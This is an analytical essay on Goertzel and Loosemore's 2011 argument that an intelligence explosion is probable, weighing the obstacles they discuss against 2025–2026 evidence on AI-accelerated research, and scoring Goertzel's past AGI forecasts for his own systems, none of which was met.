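# Goertzel and Loosemore's "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" and Goertzel's AGI forecasts

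## The essay, its authors and what it claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines improve so quickly that they leave human intelligence far behind. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (March 2011), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel went through the factors that might hold back such a process and argued against each one. Both men worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the broad range of human intellectual abilities. The essay gives no date for the first AGI, but Goertzel has given many elsewhere since at least 2001.

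### Good's argument and Sandberg's question

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would then be the last invention people need ever make. Loosemore and Goertzel end their quotation there, but Good added a condition. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological Singularity, includes it when he quotes Good: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but the error doesn't affect his argument,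 which concerns only what happens once the machine exists.

A post by the futurist Anders Sandberg on 19 January 2011 to the Extropy email list, a discussion group for futurists, prompted the essay. At a workshop on intelligence explosions, Sandberg had been struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement and how little they agreed. Some expected it to be too fast for society to adapt, so that one system would dominate; others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. He asked the list what most limits "how fast intelligence can amplify itself" and offered seven candidates: economic growth, the supply of investment, the need to gather evidence by experiment, the complexity of software, the demand for hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

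Sandberg was asking about speed, but Loosemore and Goertzel treated his list as "the case against the viability of an intelligence explosion" and promised to refute it. The change matters because a factor can greatly slow a process without preventing it.

Loosemore was then in the department of mathematical and physical sciences at Wells College in Aurora, New York. Goertzel was chairman of the AGI company Novamente and had founded the AGI conference series, according to the introduction to Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. He had earlier run Webmind, an AI company that lasted from 1997 to 2001, and since 2008 he had been developing OpenCog, an open-source framework for AGI. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services.

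H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication, ran the essay on 7 March 2011. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted it on 22 March and credited Loosemore (2011) alone. The following year, Eden, Moor and colleagues included a revised version as chapter 5 of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer collection that pairs most chapters with a critic's reply. Goertzel and Loosemore dropped an objection about quantum computing, added a paragraph on the philosopher David Chalmers and changed "refutation" to "counterargument". They also changed the ending, which altered the strength of the claim.

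### A conditional claim

The central claim in both versions is that an intelligence explosion is very likely to follow if someone builds a "self-understanding, human-level AGI". Loosemore and Goertzel mean a machine that can compete with the best human minds and reason, analytically and imaginatively, about how to improve the design of intelligent systems, including itself. A system just clever enough to work as a general household servant might deserve the name AGI, but it could not do research on AGI, so progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply humans can think.

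They therefore count the explosion as starting when a sufficiently qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", and treat everything before that as build-up. They draw the line there because whether anyone can build such a machine, and how soon, is a separate and already crowded debate, and they want to discuss only what comes after. Goertzel had helped to survey researchers on that question at a 2009 AGI conference, where a majority expected such a machine by the middle of the century. Goertzel and Loosemore call the sample "admittedly biased" and do not pursue the question further.

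In the online text, Loosemore and Goertzel also grant that one could treat their explosion as part of a much larger one that has been going on for a long time. They keep Good's term for "Phase 3" of that longer history because it would be qualitatively new from a human point of view. In the talk *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the speaker dates the explosion back millions of years, pointing to the growth of the largest brains since the Cambrian period, and notes that nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but the remark about processors exposes a weakness in the boundary, since machines can take over the work of designing machines gradually, without a clear starting date.

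The essay's starting point also differs from Good's, which Loosemore and Goertzel don't acknowledge. They credit Good with the view that a *human-level* machine would soon become a far superhuman one, but the machine in the passage they quote is already far beyond any human. Because Good's machine is by definition better than people at designing machines, Loosemore and Goertzel need an extra step to get from a machine that only equals the best people to runaway growth. One reader in the LessWrong forum thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* raised this problem, pointing out that humans also use human-level intelligence to build faster chips and nobody calls the result an explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel's answer is that a trained machine, unlike a trained scientist, can be copied and run on faster hardware. Their argument depends mostly on that answer. Another complaint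 from the thread, that "they just assume all necessary presuppositions", is less damaging, because their claim is conditional and they don't have to prove the condition.

Goertzel and Loosemore do not always keep to the condition. They end the online version by stating that the explosion "is very probably coming", which follows only if the machine is also probable. They call the machine's arrival a "high-probability outcome" but offer no argument for it. The book chapter omits both remarks and ends with only the conditional claim that the step from such a machine to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". Even this claim is hard to reconcile with their earlier warning that too many factors interact "for any kind of reliable conclusion to be reached".

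### How large and how fast

Goertzel and Loosemore measure the size of the explosion on a loose scale on which 1H is human-level general intelligence. They consider the rise from 1H to 100H or 1,000H and decline to speculate beyond it. At 1,000H, machines would make discoveries and inventions a thousand times as fast as humans now do, so a thousand years of science might take one year. In their example, a machine scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. The arithmetic roughly works if the machine never rests, because a day at a thousand times human speed is 24,000 hours of thought, or about twelve years of full-time work, and Einstein took nine years to get from the end of school to special relativity.

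Loosemore and Goertzel do not define intelligence. They write that no existing measure is precise, objective and extensible beyond the human range, and that a qualitative argument can do without one. In the book they also cite Chalmers, who argued that one needs only some quantity that rises with flexible practical ability. This is reasonable, but it leaves two different things under one label. Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish clock speed, which is the same thinking done faster, from depth of thought, which is a better way of thinking. They admit that depth is harder to increase and may have limits nobody understands. The relativity example needs only speed. Elsewhere, though, they describe machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches, and speed alone will not produce that, because a mouse that thought a thousand times faster would still think like a mouse. They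 argue most directly for a thousandfold increase in research output, while the comparison with mice also needs a gain in depth.

They are looser still about the speed of the explosion itself. The Springer abstract speaks of the "relatively rapid" creation of ever more intelligent systems and the "rapid emergence" of dramatically superhuman ones. But in the chapter, Loosemore and Goertzel accept that a century-long climb to 1,000H would be "an explosion of sorts", which they liken to at least a period of Inflation, if not a Big Bang. They reason that machines creating more powerful minds would be new at any speed, since humans can currently only have babies "of power 1H".

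Goertzel and Loosemore also describe two quicker cases. If the first AGI needs a costly supercomputer with unusual hardware, and its owners move slowly, its intelligence might take five years to double. If it runs on open-source software and ordinary hardware, as Goertzel intended OpenCog to do, doubling might take two months. They call the underlying difference between the cases "fairly minor", but accept that governments and individuals would have far more time to adapt in the five-year case.

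Going from 1H to 1,000H takes about ten doublings. At a constant pace, the two-month case takes about twenty months and the five-year case about fifty years. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because a smarter machine does faster research, the totals fall to just under four months and just under ten years. Which pattern holds depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky identifies this as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but Loosemore and Goertzel do not estimate it.

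Goertzel was more definite in a 2014 blog post. A takeoff is the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI, and a "hard" takeoff takes minutes to months. Goertzel used "semi-hard" for one that lasts a few years. A semi-hard takeoff that reached 1,000H in three years would require a doubling about every three and a half months, which is close to the essay's fast case and far from its slow one. The title of his earlier abstract on the Springer volume's website, *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (Goertzel 2011), suggests an even faster takeoff.

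Other writers use stricter definitions. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, from the Future of Life Institute, cites a survey that defines an explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. A steady century-long climb to 1,000H would speed progress up by a factor of only about 1.4 in five years, and the five-year doubling by a factor of two, so only the two-month case would meet the survey's definition. The essay's loose definition can also hide agreement. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) argue that what has improved over human history is "techne", roughly practical know-how, rather than intelligence. If a machine overtook people in techne, they argue, the transition would probably be a prolonged one that human organisations could control. They present this as an alternative to an explosion, though it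 could count as one by the essay's most generous standard.

The essay makes a modest claim, that machines would eventually far surpass the human level, and a bolder one, that they would do so quickly. The modest claim is much easier to defend, but the bolder one makes the subject urgent and is the one Sandberg asked about.

### Bishop's commentary

Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, wrote the reply printed after the chapter. He left the technical details to others and looked for assumptions that might not hold. He accepted that machine intelligence would keep developing after the first AGI, but doubted that the word "explosive" was justified, because Loosemore and Goertzel never specify a rate. He observed that the only known case of one intelligent being creating another will have taken some 50,000 years. His complaint about the definition is fair, but the 50,000 years are weak evidence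 about speed, because humans spent most of that time working up to writing, mathematics and electricity, and a machine would begin with all of them.

Bishop also objected that Goertzel and Loosemore picture the first AGI as a single machine, when a team of communicating machines seems more likely. The objection has little force, because they expect the owners of a trained AGI to copy it into "an instant community of collaborating experts". Later writers have made such copies central to their arguments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, imagines millions of automated AI researchers working at once. If anything, having many machines makes an explosion more plausible, provided there is hardware to run them.

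Bishop's most searching criticism is that there is no reason to assume an AGI would understand itself. Humans do not understand the design of their own minds, he wrote, and they might build an AGI without ever doing so. In a passage of the online essay that they cut from the book, Goertzel and Loosemore argue that an AGI has every form of intelligence that humans have, so if some humans understand how it works, as they expect, the AGI can too. This assumes that the builders understand what they have built. Bishop's counterexample was a large neural network, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. He went too far in calling it "literally impossible" to understand such a system's judgments, but the example is a good one. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and their makers can explain the code and the training procedure far better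 than they can explain what the network has learned.

The objection defeats the prerequisite as Goertzel and Loosemore state it. It is weaker against the explosion itself, because a system can improve a mind without understanding it. The system can change something in the training procedure, measure the result and keep whatever helps. Evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding, and human engineers have made much of their recent progress in a similar way. Aschenbrenner describes some of the biggest advances in machine learning as "straightforward and hacky": adding a normalisation step, adding a layer's input back to its output, fixing a bug. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has already done a little of this work, including finding better algorithms for training neural networks and running experiments to improve AI systems step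 by step. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. A system could add to the intelligence available by designing or building better chips, without understanding its own mind.

"Able to improve its successors" would thus be a better prerequisite than "able to understand its own design", and easier to meet. But it weakens the argument for speed. An engineer who understands a machine can often predict which changes will help, whereas one who does not must try them, and every trial takes time and computing power.

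## Would anything slow the explosion down?

Slow trial and error is one of seven possible obstacles that Loosemore and Goertzel discuss. Six come from Sandberg's list, with economic growth and investment treated as one, and the seventh is quantum computing. To several of these, they reply that even if the obstacle is real, the machine can become more intelligent by running on faster hardware. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how easily an AGI could get faster hardware, which in turn depends on experiments.

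### Bandwidth, the speed of light and quantum computing

Bandwidth is the rate at which information can move between machines or within one. Loosemore and Goertzel doubt that bandwidth between machines would slow the explosion much, because research divides into many separate problems and AGIs would rarely sit idle waiting for a free channel. Bandwidth within a machine could matter more. If every part of its working memory had to connect to every other part, doubling the memory would roughly quadruple the connections. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that this might restrict depth of thought, but they don't expect it to restrict clock speed at first, because neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond and electronic components are far faster.

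Goertzel and Loosemore give much the same reply to the objection that the speed of light would slow the explosion. They argue that the brain works with "pipes filled with fluid and slow molecular gates", so switching to silicon and copper should allow a thousandfold speed-up before signal delays matter.

This is a good reason to think that physics permits a mind a thousand times as fast as a human one, but a weaker reason to think that the first AGI could achieve such a speed-up. That machine would presumably already run on silicon chips that switch billions of times a second. If it still thought only about as fast as a person, it would already be using silicon's speed advantage over neurons, and it would need better chips or more of them to go faster.

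Quantum computing is the least important of the possible obstacles. Loosemore and Goertzel find no evidence that human intelligence depends on it, and say that if it did, this would only delay the explosion until suitable machines were built. Once an AGI exists, it already has the kind of computer it needs, so cutting this objection from the book did not weaken their argument.

### Investment and software

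AGI research attracted little money in 2011. Loosemore and Goertzel expected that to change once someone demonstrated a powerful system, because companies would want the profits and governments would race to be first, as in the Apollo programme. They also found it hard to believe that AGI would never have an investment boom like the internet's in the late 1990s. They were right about the boom. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

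However, companies are already spending heavily on AI. If they still are when the first AGI arrives, it will prompt less new investment than Loosemore and Goertzel supposed. Revenue also cannot grow eightfold every year for long in a world economy that grows by a few per cent, unless AI raises that rate too. Economic growth could still limit how much hardware the companies can buy, although Loosemore and Goertzel thought it would "quickly become irrelevant".

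Goertzel and Loosemore imagine an AGI that finds its own program too complicated to improve. They answer that it "could always leave the software alone and develop faster hardware". However, faster hardware raises clock speed but not depth of thought. They expect an AGI to be a better programmer than people are, since it could connect directly to programming tools, but they say their argument doesn't depend on this.

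"Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" also assumes that an AGI could keep designing faster hardware. A reader in the LessWrong thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* objected that chip design contains hard computational problems. Laying out a circuit can involve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, and organising memory can involve a similar puzzle called graph colouring. For both, the running time of every known exact method becomes unmanageable as the problem grows. If, for example, each extra component doubled the time needed, a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about ten more components in the same time, so each generation of chips would help less in designing the next.

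This barrier is probably lower than it first seems, because engineers need only a good layout, not the best possible one, and approximate methods find good layouts quickly. The objection is a reason to expect diminishing returns from faster hardware, but not a halt.

### Copying an expert

In their reply about hardware, Loosemore and Goertzel describe the main mechanism of the explosion, which is copying trained AGIs. The copies would design better AGIs and chips, and the better chips would run more copies.

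If each copy of the AGI needed a top supercomputer, the explosion would start slowly. Goertzel and Loosemore guess that a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. They regard this as an initial delay, because hardware costs would fall and feedback would then drive the explosion.

Better algorithms would help too, because each copy would need less computing power and more copies could run on the same chips. But copies working in parallel also duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model where doubling research effort can yield less than double the rate of progress. Hardware could also remain scarce well after the explosion begins. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four shortages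 that could hold back self-improving AI: human labour, and computing power for training models, running them and doing experiments.

### Slow experiments

To build a faster computer, an AGI would have to set up a hardware laboratory and gather new data, and some of that work, such as growing silicon crystals, takes time. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that not everything can be hurried. But they suggest that a clever enough experimenter might not have to wait for a crystal to grow, because some "micro-experiments" could yield the same information sooner, and that nanotechnology might speed up many other processes.

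A second reader in the LessWrong thread pointed out that the AGI would first have to invent these methods without their help, and doubted that extra thinking time speeds up discovery very much. A faster mind can read the existing literature sooner, but new data require "real-world feedback and a huge amount of dumb luck".

Loosemore and Goertzel's main defence is an argument from coincidence. They write that research today is short of good scientists. Companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They find it implausible that laboratories have also reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments, since two unrelated limits would have had to arrive at the same time. They conclude that the physical limit must lie "further up the road, out of sight", and that more scientists would find quicker ways to experiment.

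This argument is persuasive about physical limits. Few people would claim that experiments already run as fast as the laws of physics allow, and twice as many scientists would surely find some better methods. But even an experiment that is far from any physical limit can hold up research if it is slow or expensive compared with the thinking that goes into it.

At that level, the two shortages occur together because of managers' decisions, not by coincidence. A laboratory with idle equipment hires more people, and one with idle people buys more equipment. A well-run laboratory adjusts its budget until another dollar spent on staff produces about as much progress as another dollar spent on experiments. Both are then scarce, and more of either would help. One would expect complaints in such a laboratory that scientists are expensive, so these complaints are weak evidence of what would happen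 if scientists suddenly became cheap and experiments did not.

A simple illustration gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that a share *f* of the time a research project takes cannot be sped up at all, and that an AGI does everything else 1,000 times faster. The project as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/1000)

If *f*, the share of research work that can't be sped up, is 20%, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed raises research output about 5 times. If *f* is 1%, the gain is about 91, and a hundredfold gain requires *f* to be below 1%. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The percentages are invented, and Loosemore and Goertzel could fairly reply that *f* would not stay fixed, since a better researcher finds ways around slow steps. But *f* would have to fall a very long way, to about 0.1% for a gain of 500.

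Goertzel and Loosemore partly concede that the speed of physical experiments could limit the explosion. At the end of the online essay, they say their thousand years of science in one year depends on "assuming that the speed of physical experimentation did not become a significant factor", but whether it would is what's in dispute.

### Evidence from AI research

AI research is a favourable case for Loosemore and Goertzel because most of its experiments run on computers and don't depend on slow physical processes such as crystal growth. The experiments still need computing power, or compute, so the question is whether more and better thinking can make up for a shortage of it.

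Whitfill and Wu (2025) model this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ, where *A* is the quality of today's algorithms, *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, including AI workers. The exponent φ captures whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ allows for duplicated effort. The function *F* combines compute and labour into research effort, with an elasticity of substitution σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can replace missing compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort however many AI workers there are.

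Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI can fully replace human researchers, hold the amount of hardware fixed, and ask whether growth becomes explosive. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. This would mean that even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

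To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute replace each other easily. But larger models need larger experiments. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

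They do not choose between the two results, and their data are too weak to show which is right. For instance, they had no direct figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Their model describes the explosion itself, but the spending figures come from the period leading up to it, when humans did the research.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether a better researcher needs less experimentation, which is close to the claim about micro-experiments. For each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt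 on each problem was the standard for comparison.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as that standard to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Part of this may come from better predictions, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. In a separate test of predicting experiments' scores, models had closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows.

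These results support Loosemore and Goertzel's argument that intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, and the reduction is growing quickly. But the quality of the models' final answers improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, although none of the human experts' did either. The problems also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, efficiency roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

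*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The result is early and uses a single human method for comparison. Like TasteVal, it belongs to the build-up, and it suggests that the models Epoch tested could not yet do the work of the AGI researcher in the essay.

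AI can speed up research without reaching that point. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, argued that if researchers once spent half their time on code and the other half were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double their output of both code and results. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the extra code is worth little.

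The broadest measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

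Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on the essay, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

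A doubling of overall progress may reflect a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes this case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that better models come from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and by perhaps ten times once the easy ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, which would mean that a bottleneck has already slowed the acceleration without stopping it.

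Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. As with the well-run laboratory, his point is that people and experiments become scarce together because companies keep them in balance.

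Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If that relationship held far beyond the observed range, a thousandfold increase in labour with no additional compute would speed up software progress about 45 times, which is a large increase but well short of 1,000H. All of these estimates concern the build-up, in which AI systems assist human researchers. An AGI that could replace the researchers might change the relationship.

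### How probable is "probable"?

Loosemore and Goertzel consider the objections one at a time, find each unlikely to matter, and conclude that there is "no good reason to believe" the explosion would fail to follow. But a rapid explosion requires all seven obstacles to be harmless. If they were independent and each were 90% likely to be harmless, the chance that all seven would be harmless is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. To be 90% confident overall, one would need to be about 98.5% confident about each.

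In reality, the obstacles are not independent. Several of the replies depend on faster hardware, so they tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the chance that all seven obstacles are harmless higher than 48%. The obstacles also deserve different odds. If six of them each had a 99% chance of being harmless and slow experiments had a 70% chance, the combined chance would be about 66%, and nearly all the doubt would come from experiments. An obstacle that does have an effect might also only slow progress, leaving something that Loosemore and Goertzel would still call an explosion.

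In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen treated the rise from human-level machines to far more intelligent ones as a single step, rather than dividing it up in this way. He argued that a reasonable person could give that step any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Going much higher means dismissing the possibility of a bottleneck that nobody yet understands, and going much lower means claiming a deep insight into why machines could not improve themselves. One of his readers complained that if every step gets a similar range, the final answer depends on how many steps one chooses to count, and the complaint applies equally to the 48%.

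Nielsen's range is wide, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not justify a much narrower one. The central question is whether thinking can replace experiments, and the evidence on it includes two contradictory estimates and a redacted analysis. His range is consistent with calling an explosion "probable", as the essay's title does, but not with the claim that it is beyond "serious doubt".

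## Forecasts about his own systems, 2001 to 2020

Goertzel has long hoped to build the first AGI himself. His forecasts about his own systems should be among his best informed, since he knew the designs, the staff and the budgets. They are hard to score fairly, though, because most depended on funding he didn't have.

### The forecasts and their scores

The two earliest forecasts date from spring 2001, when Webmind was running out of money. Webmind gave a completion date for its AI engine in a notice announcing its likely bankruptcy. Goertzel gave a longer timetable in the essay *Webmind* (April 2001), which he wrote while his team was looking for new funding. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The Singularity is the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In the blog post *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010),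 he worked out the price of an "AGI toddler". The following year OpenCog published a roadmap to human-level AGI and beyond. Goertzel also set dates for "V2", his name for the stage of a convincing demonstration.

A forecast is a hit if the system reached the target by the deadline and a miss if it did not. It is "condition not met" if Goertzel attached a condition when he made the forecast and the condition never came about. Explanations he gave only afterwards don't count as conditions. A forecast is still open if its deadline hasn't passed, and it gets no score if its target is too vague to check. Where he gave a range, the deadline is the end of the range. "A couple of years" means two and "a few" means three. Other companies' systems don't count, because these forecasts concern his own.

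On these rules there are no hits, and no forecast is still open.

| Forecast | Target | Deadline | Stated condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind notice, 2001 | Engine with "true human-level intelligence" | Mid-2002 | None | Missed |
| Webmind essay, 2001 | First version, able to converse and learn | April 2003 | New funding | Condition not met |
| Webmind essay, 2001 | Version that rivals humans overall | About 2005 | New funding | Condition not met |
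| Webmind essay, 2001 | Version far smarter than humans | About 2008 | New funding | Condition not met |
| "Ten Years" talk, 2006 | Positive Singularity | 2016, later 2017 and 2020 | A real effort | Condition not met |
| Blog post, 2010 | AGI toddler | Five years after work starts | $25 million | Condition not met |
| OpenCog roadmap, 2011 | Toddler-level game character | 2012 | Design roughly right | Missed |
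| OpenCog roadmap, 2011 | Complete "proto-AGI" mind | 2014 | Design roughly right | Missed |
| OpenCog roadmap, 2011 | Advanced learning and reasoning | 2016 | Design roughly right | Too vague |
| OpenCog roadmap, 2011 | Artificial scientist and household robot | 2018 | Design roughly right | Missed |
| OpenCog roadmap, 2011 | Human-level AGI | 2021 | Design roughly right | Missed |
| OpenCog roadmap, 2011 | Advanced self-improvement | 2023 | Design roughly right | Missed |
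| V2 | Convincing demonstration | 2020, later 2025 | Unclear | Missed twice |

### Webmind

In its bankruptcy notice, Webmind claimed more for 2002 than its chief designer, Goertzel, did in his essay, which appeared at about the same time. The company wrote that its engine would display human-level intelligence when complete, and that completion had been due in mid-2002. Goertzel expected to finish a first version in 9 to 24 months, a range that includes mid-2002, but he thought this version would be "significantly stupider than humans overall". A rival to humans might follow a couple of years later, and something dramatically smarter a few years after that. In another version of the essay, *The Webmind AI Engine* (April 2001), he gave 18 to 24 months for the first version, so even the low end of his range was uncertain by a factor of two.

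The essay also contains an early form of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Goertzel planned to teach the system programming and AI theory, and then let it rewrite its own code. He expected it to take "years rather than hours" from there to reach superhuman intelligence, a pace much like that of the semi-hard takeoff he described later.

The essay's forecasts all assumed that the team would find new funding. Goertzel didn't name a sum, but by his own account his next company, Novamente, never had enough, so the forecasts can't be judged right or wrong. The date in the notice had no such condition. Any company's schedule arguably assumes that the company will survive, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, but the engine was too far from human level to reach it by mid-2002 even if the money had lasted.

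Goertzel described its state a week after the closure in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), an account of what went wrong. In 1999 his team had thought they were close to real intelligence, but the program's growing complexity forced them to rewrite its core from scratch. By the end of 2000 they again thought they were close. Version 0.5, completed at the start of 2001, ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting settings. The team could find good values for them only by experiment, and the system was too slow for that.

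Slow experiments had stopped Goertzel's own project, although he and Loosemore would later think this obstacle unlikely to matter. The episode also offers some support for their reply that clever people find ways around such obstacles. The system had run to more than 750,000 lines of code, and one engineer rewrote its most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of a faster language. Goertzel expected the redesign to make the system several orders of magnitude faster. But the added speed would only have let the team begin teaching and tuning the system, with about fifteen months left before the deadline.

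### "Ten years, if we really tried"

Goertzel said his ten-year figure described what people could achieve with effort and was not a prediction. He thought the date of the Singularity depended on how much work people chose to put into AGI. On this reading, the figure resembles a builder's estimate that a house will take a year, which isn't proved wrong if nobody hires the builder.

However, an estimate of how long a project will take should count from when the work begins. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference for futurists, Goertzel recalled the title of his 2006 talk and told the audience that he had only seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009), which was blogging from the hall. If the ten years measured a serious effort that hadn't started, he should still have had ten years left. Seven makes sense only if he was counting from 2006, which turns the estimate into a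 fixed date, 2016. He may have been joking. But he later derived deadlines of 2017 and 2020 from the same ten years, and audiences will remember a date better than the condition attached to it.

The condition is also vague. Goertzel didn't say how many people or how much money would count as really trying, so he could judge afterwards whether anyone had.

### The OpenCog roadmap

The roadmap of 2011 is much easier to test. OpenCog described the schedule as "an effort to balance ambition with realism". The developers could have started many of the tasks planned for 2013 and 2014 straight away, but put them off because they had too few people, so more funding would bring the dates forward. They also warned that some tasks would come sooner or later than planned, because their money came from several funders with their own goals, and that the whole timeline might stretch if the design turned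 out to be badly wrong or incomplete.

The second warning doesn't excuse a missed forecast, because the roadmap was largely a forecast that the design would work. If the dates pass and the system doesn't appear, that is some evidence against the design. The warning about funding could excuse a delay of a year or two, but it is a weaker excuse for a twelve-year plan in which none of the later stages arrived.

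The first stage, for 2011 and 2012, was a character in a virtual world with "toddler-level" intelligence. It would hold simple conversations in English, ask about instructions it didn't understand, and work out how objects were related without seeing them all. OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a more detailed plan for those two years, set a date for each release. By 15 July 2011, a character would learn from a human player in a world of blocks. By March 2012, it would play hide-and-seek, which requires some idea of what another player knows. Version 1.0 would follow on 31 December 2012. The developers expected to reach most of these milestones with existing funding, but some of the vision and language work depended on a fundraising drive.

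This makes the toddler forecast the fairest test in the roadmap, and it failed. In late 2013 Goertzel and his colleagues still projected that building a machine with the general intelligence of a three- to five-year-old would take five years and tens of millions of dollars. The forecast for the second stage, a complete and integrated "proto-AGI" mind by 2014, also failed. That year, in *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu described the complex architectures meant for AGI as "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

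The target was probably unclear from the start. In October 2010, Goertzel thought an AGI toddler would take 33 people about five years. A few months later, OpenCog's roadmap set a goal of toddler-level intelligence within two years, with a far smaller team. Either the team had become much more optimistic, or the roadmap's "toddler" meant something much simpler, a game character that behaved somewhat like a small child.

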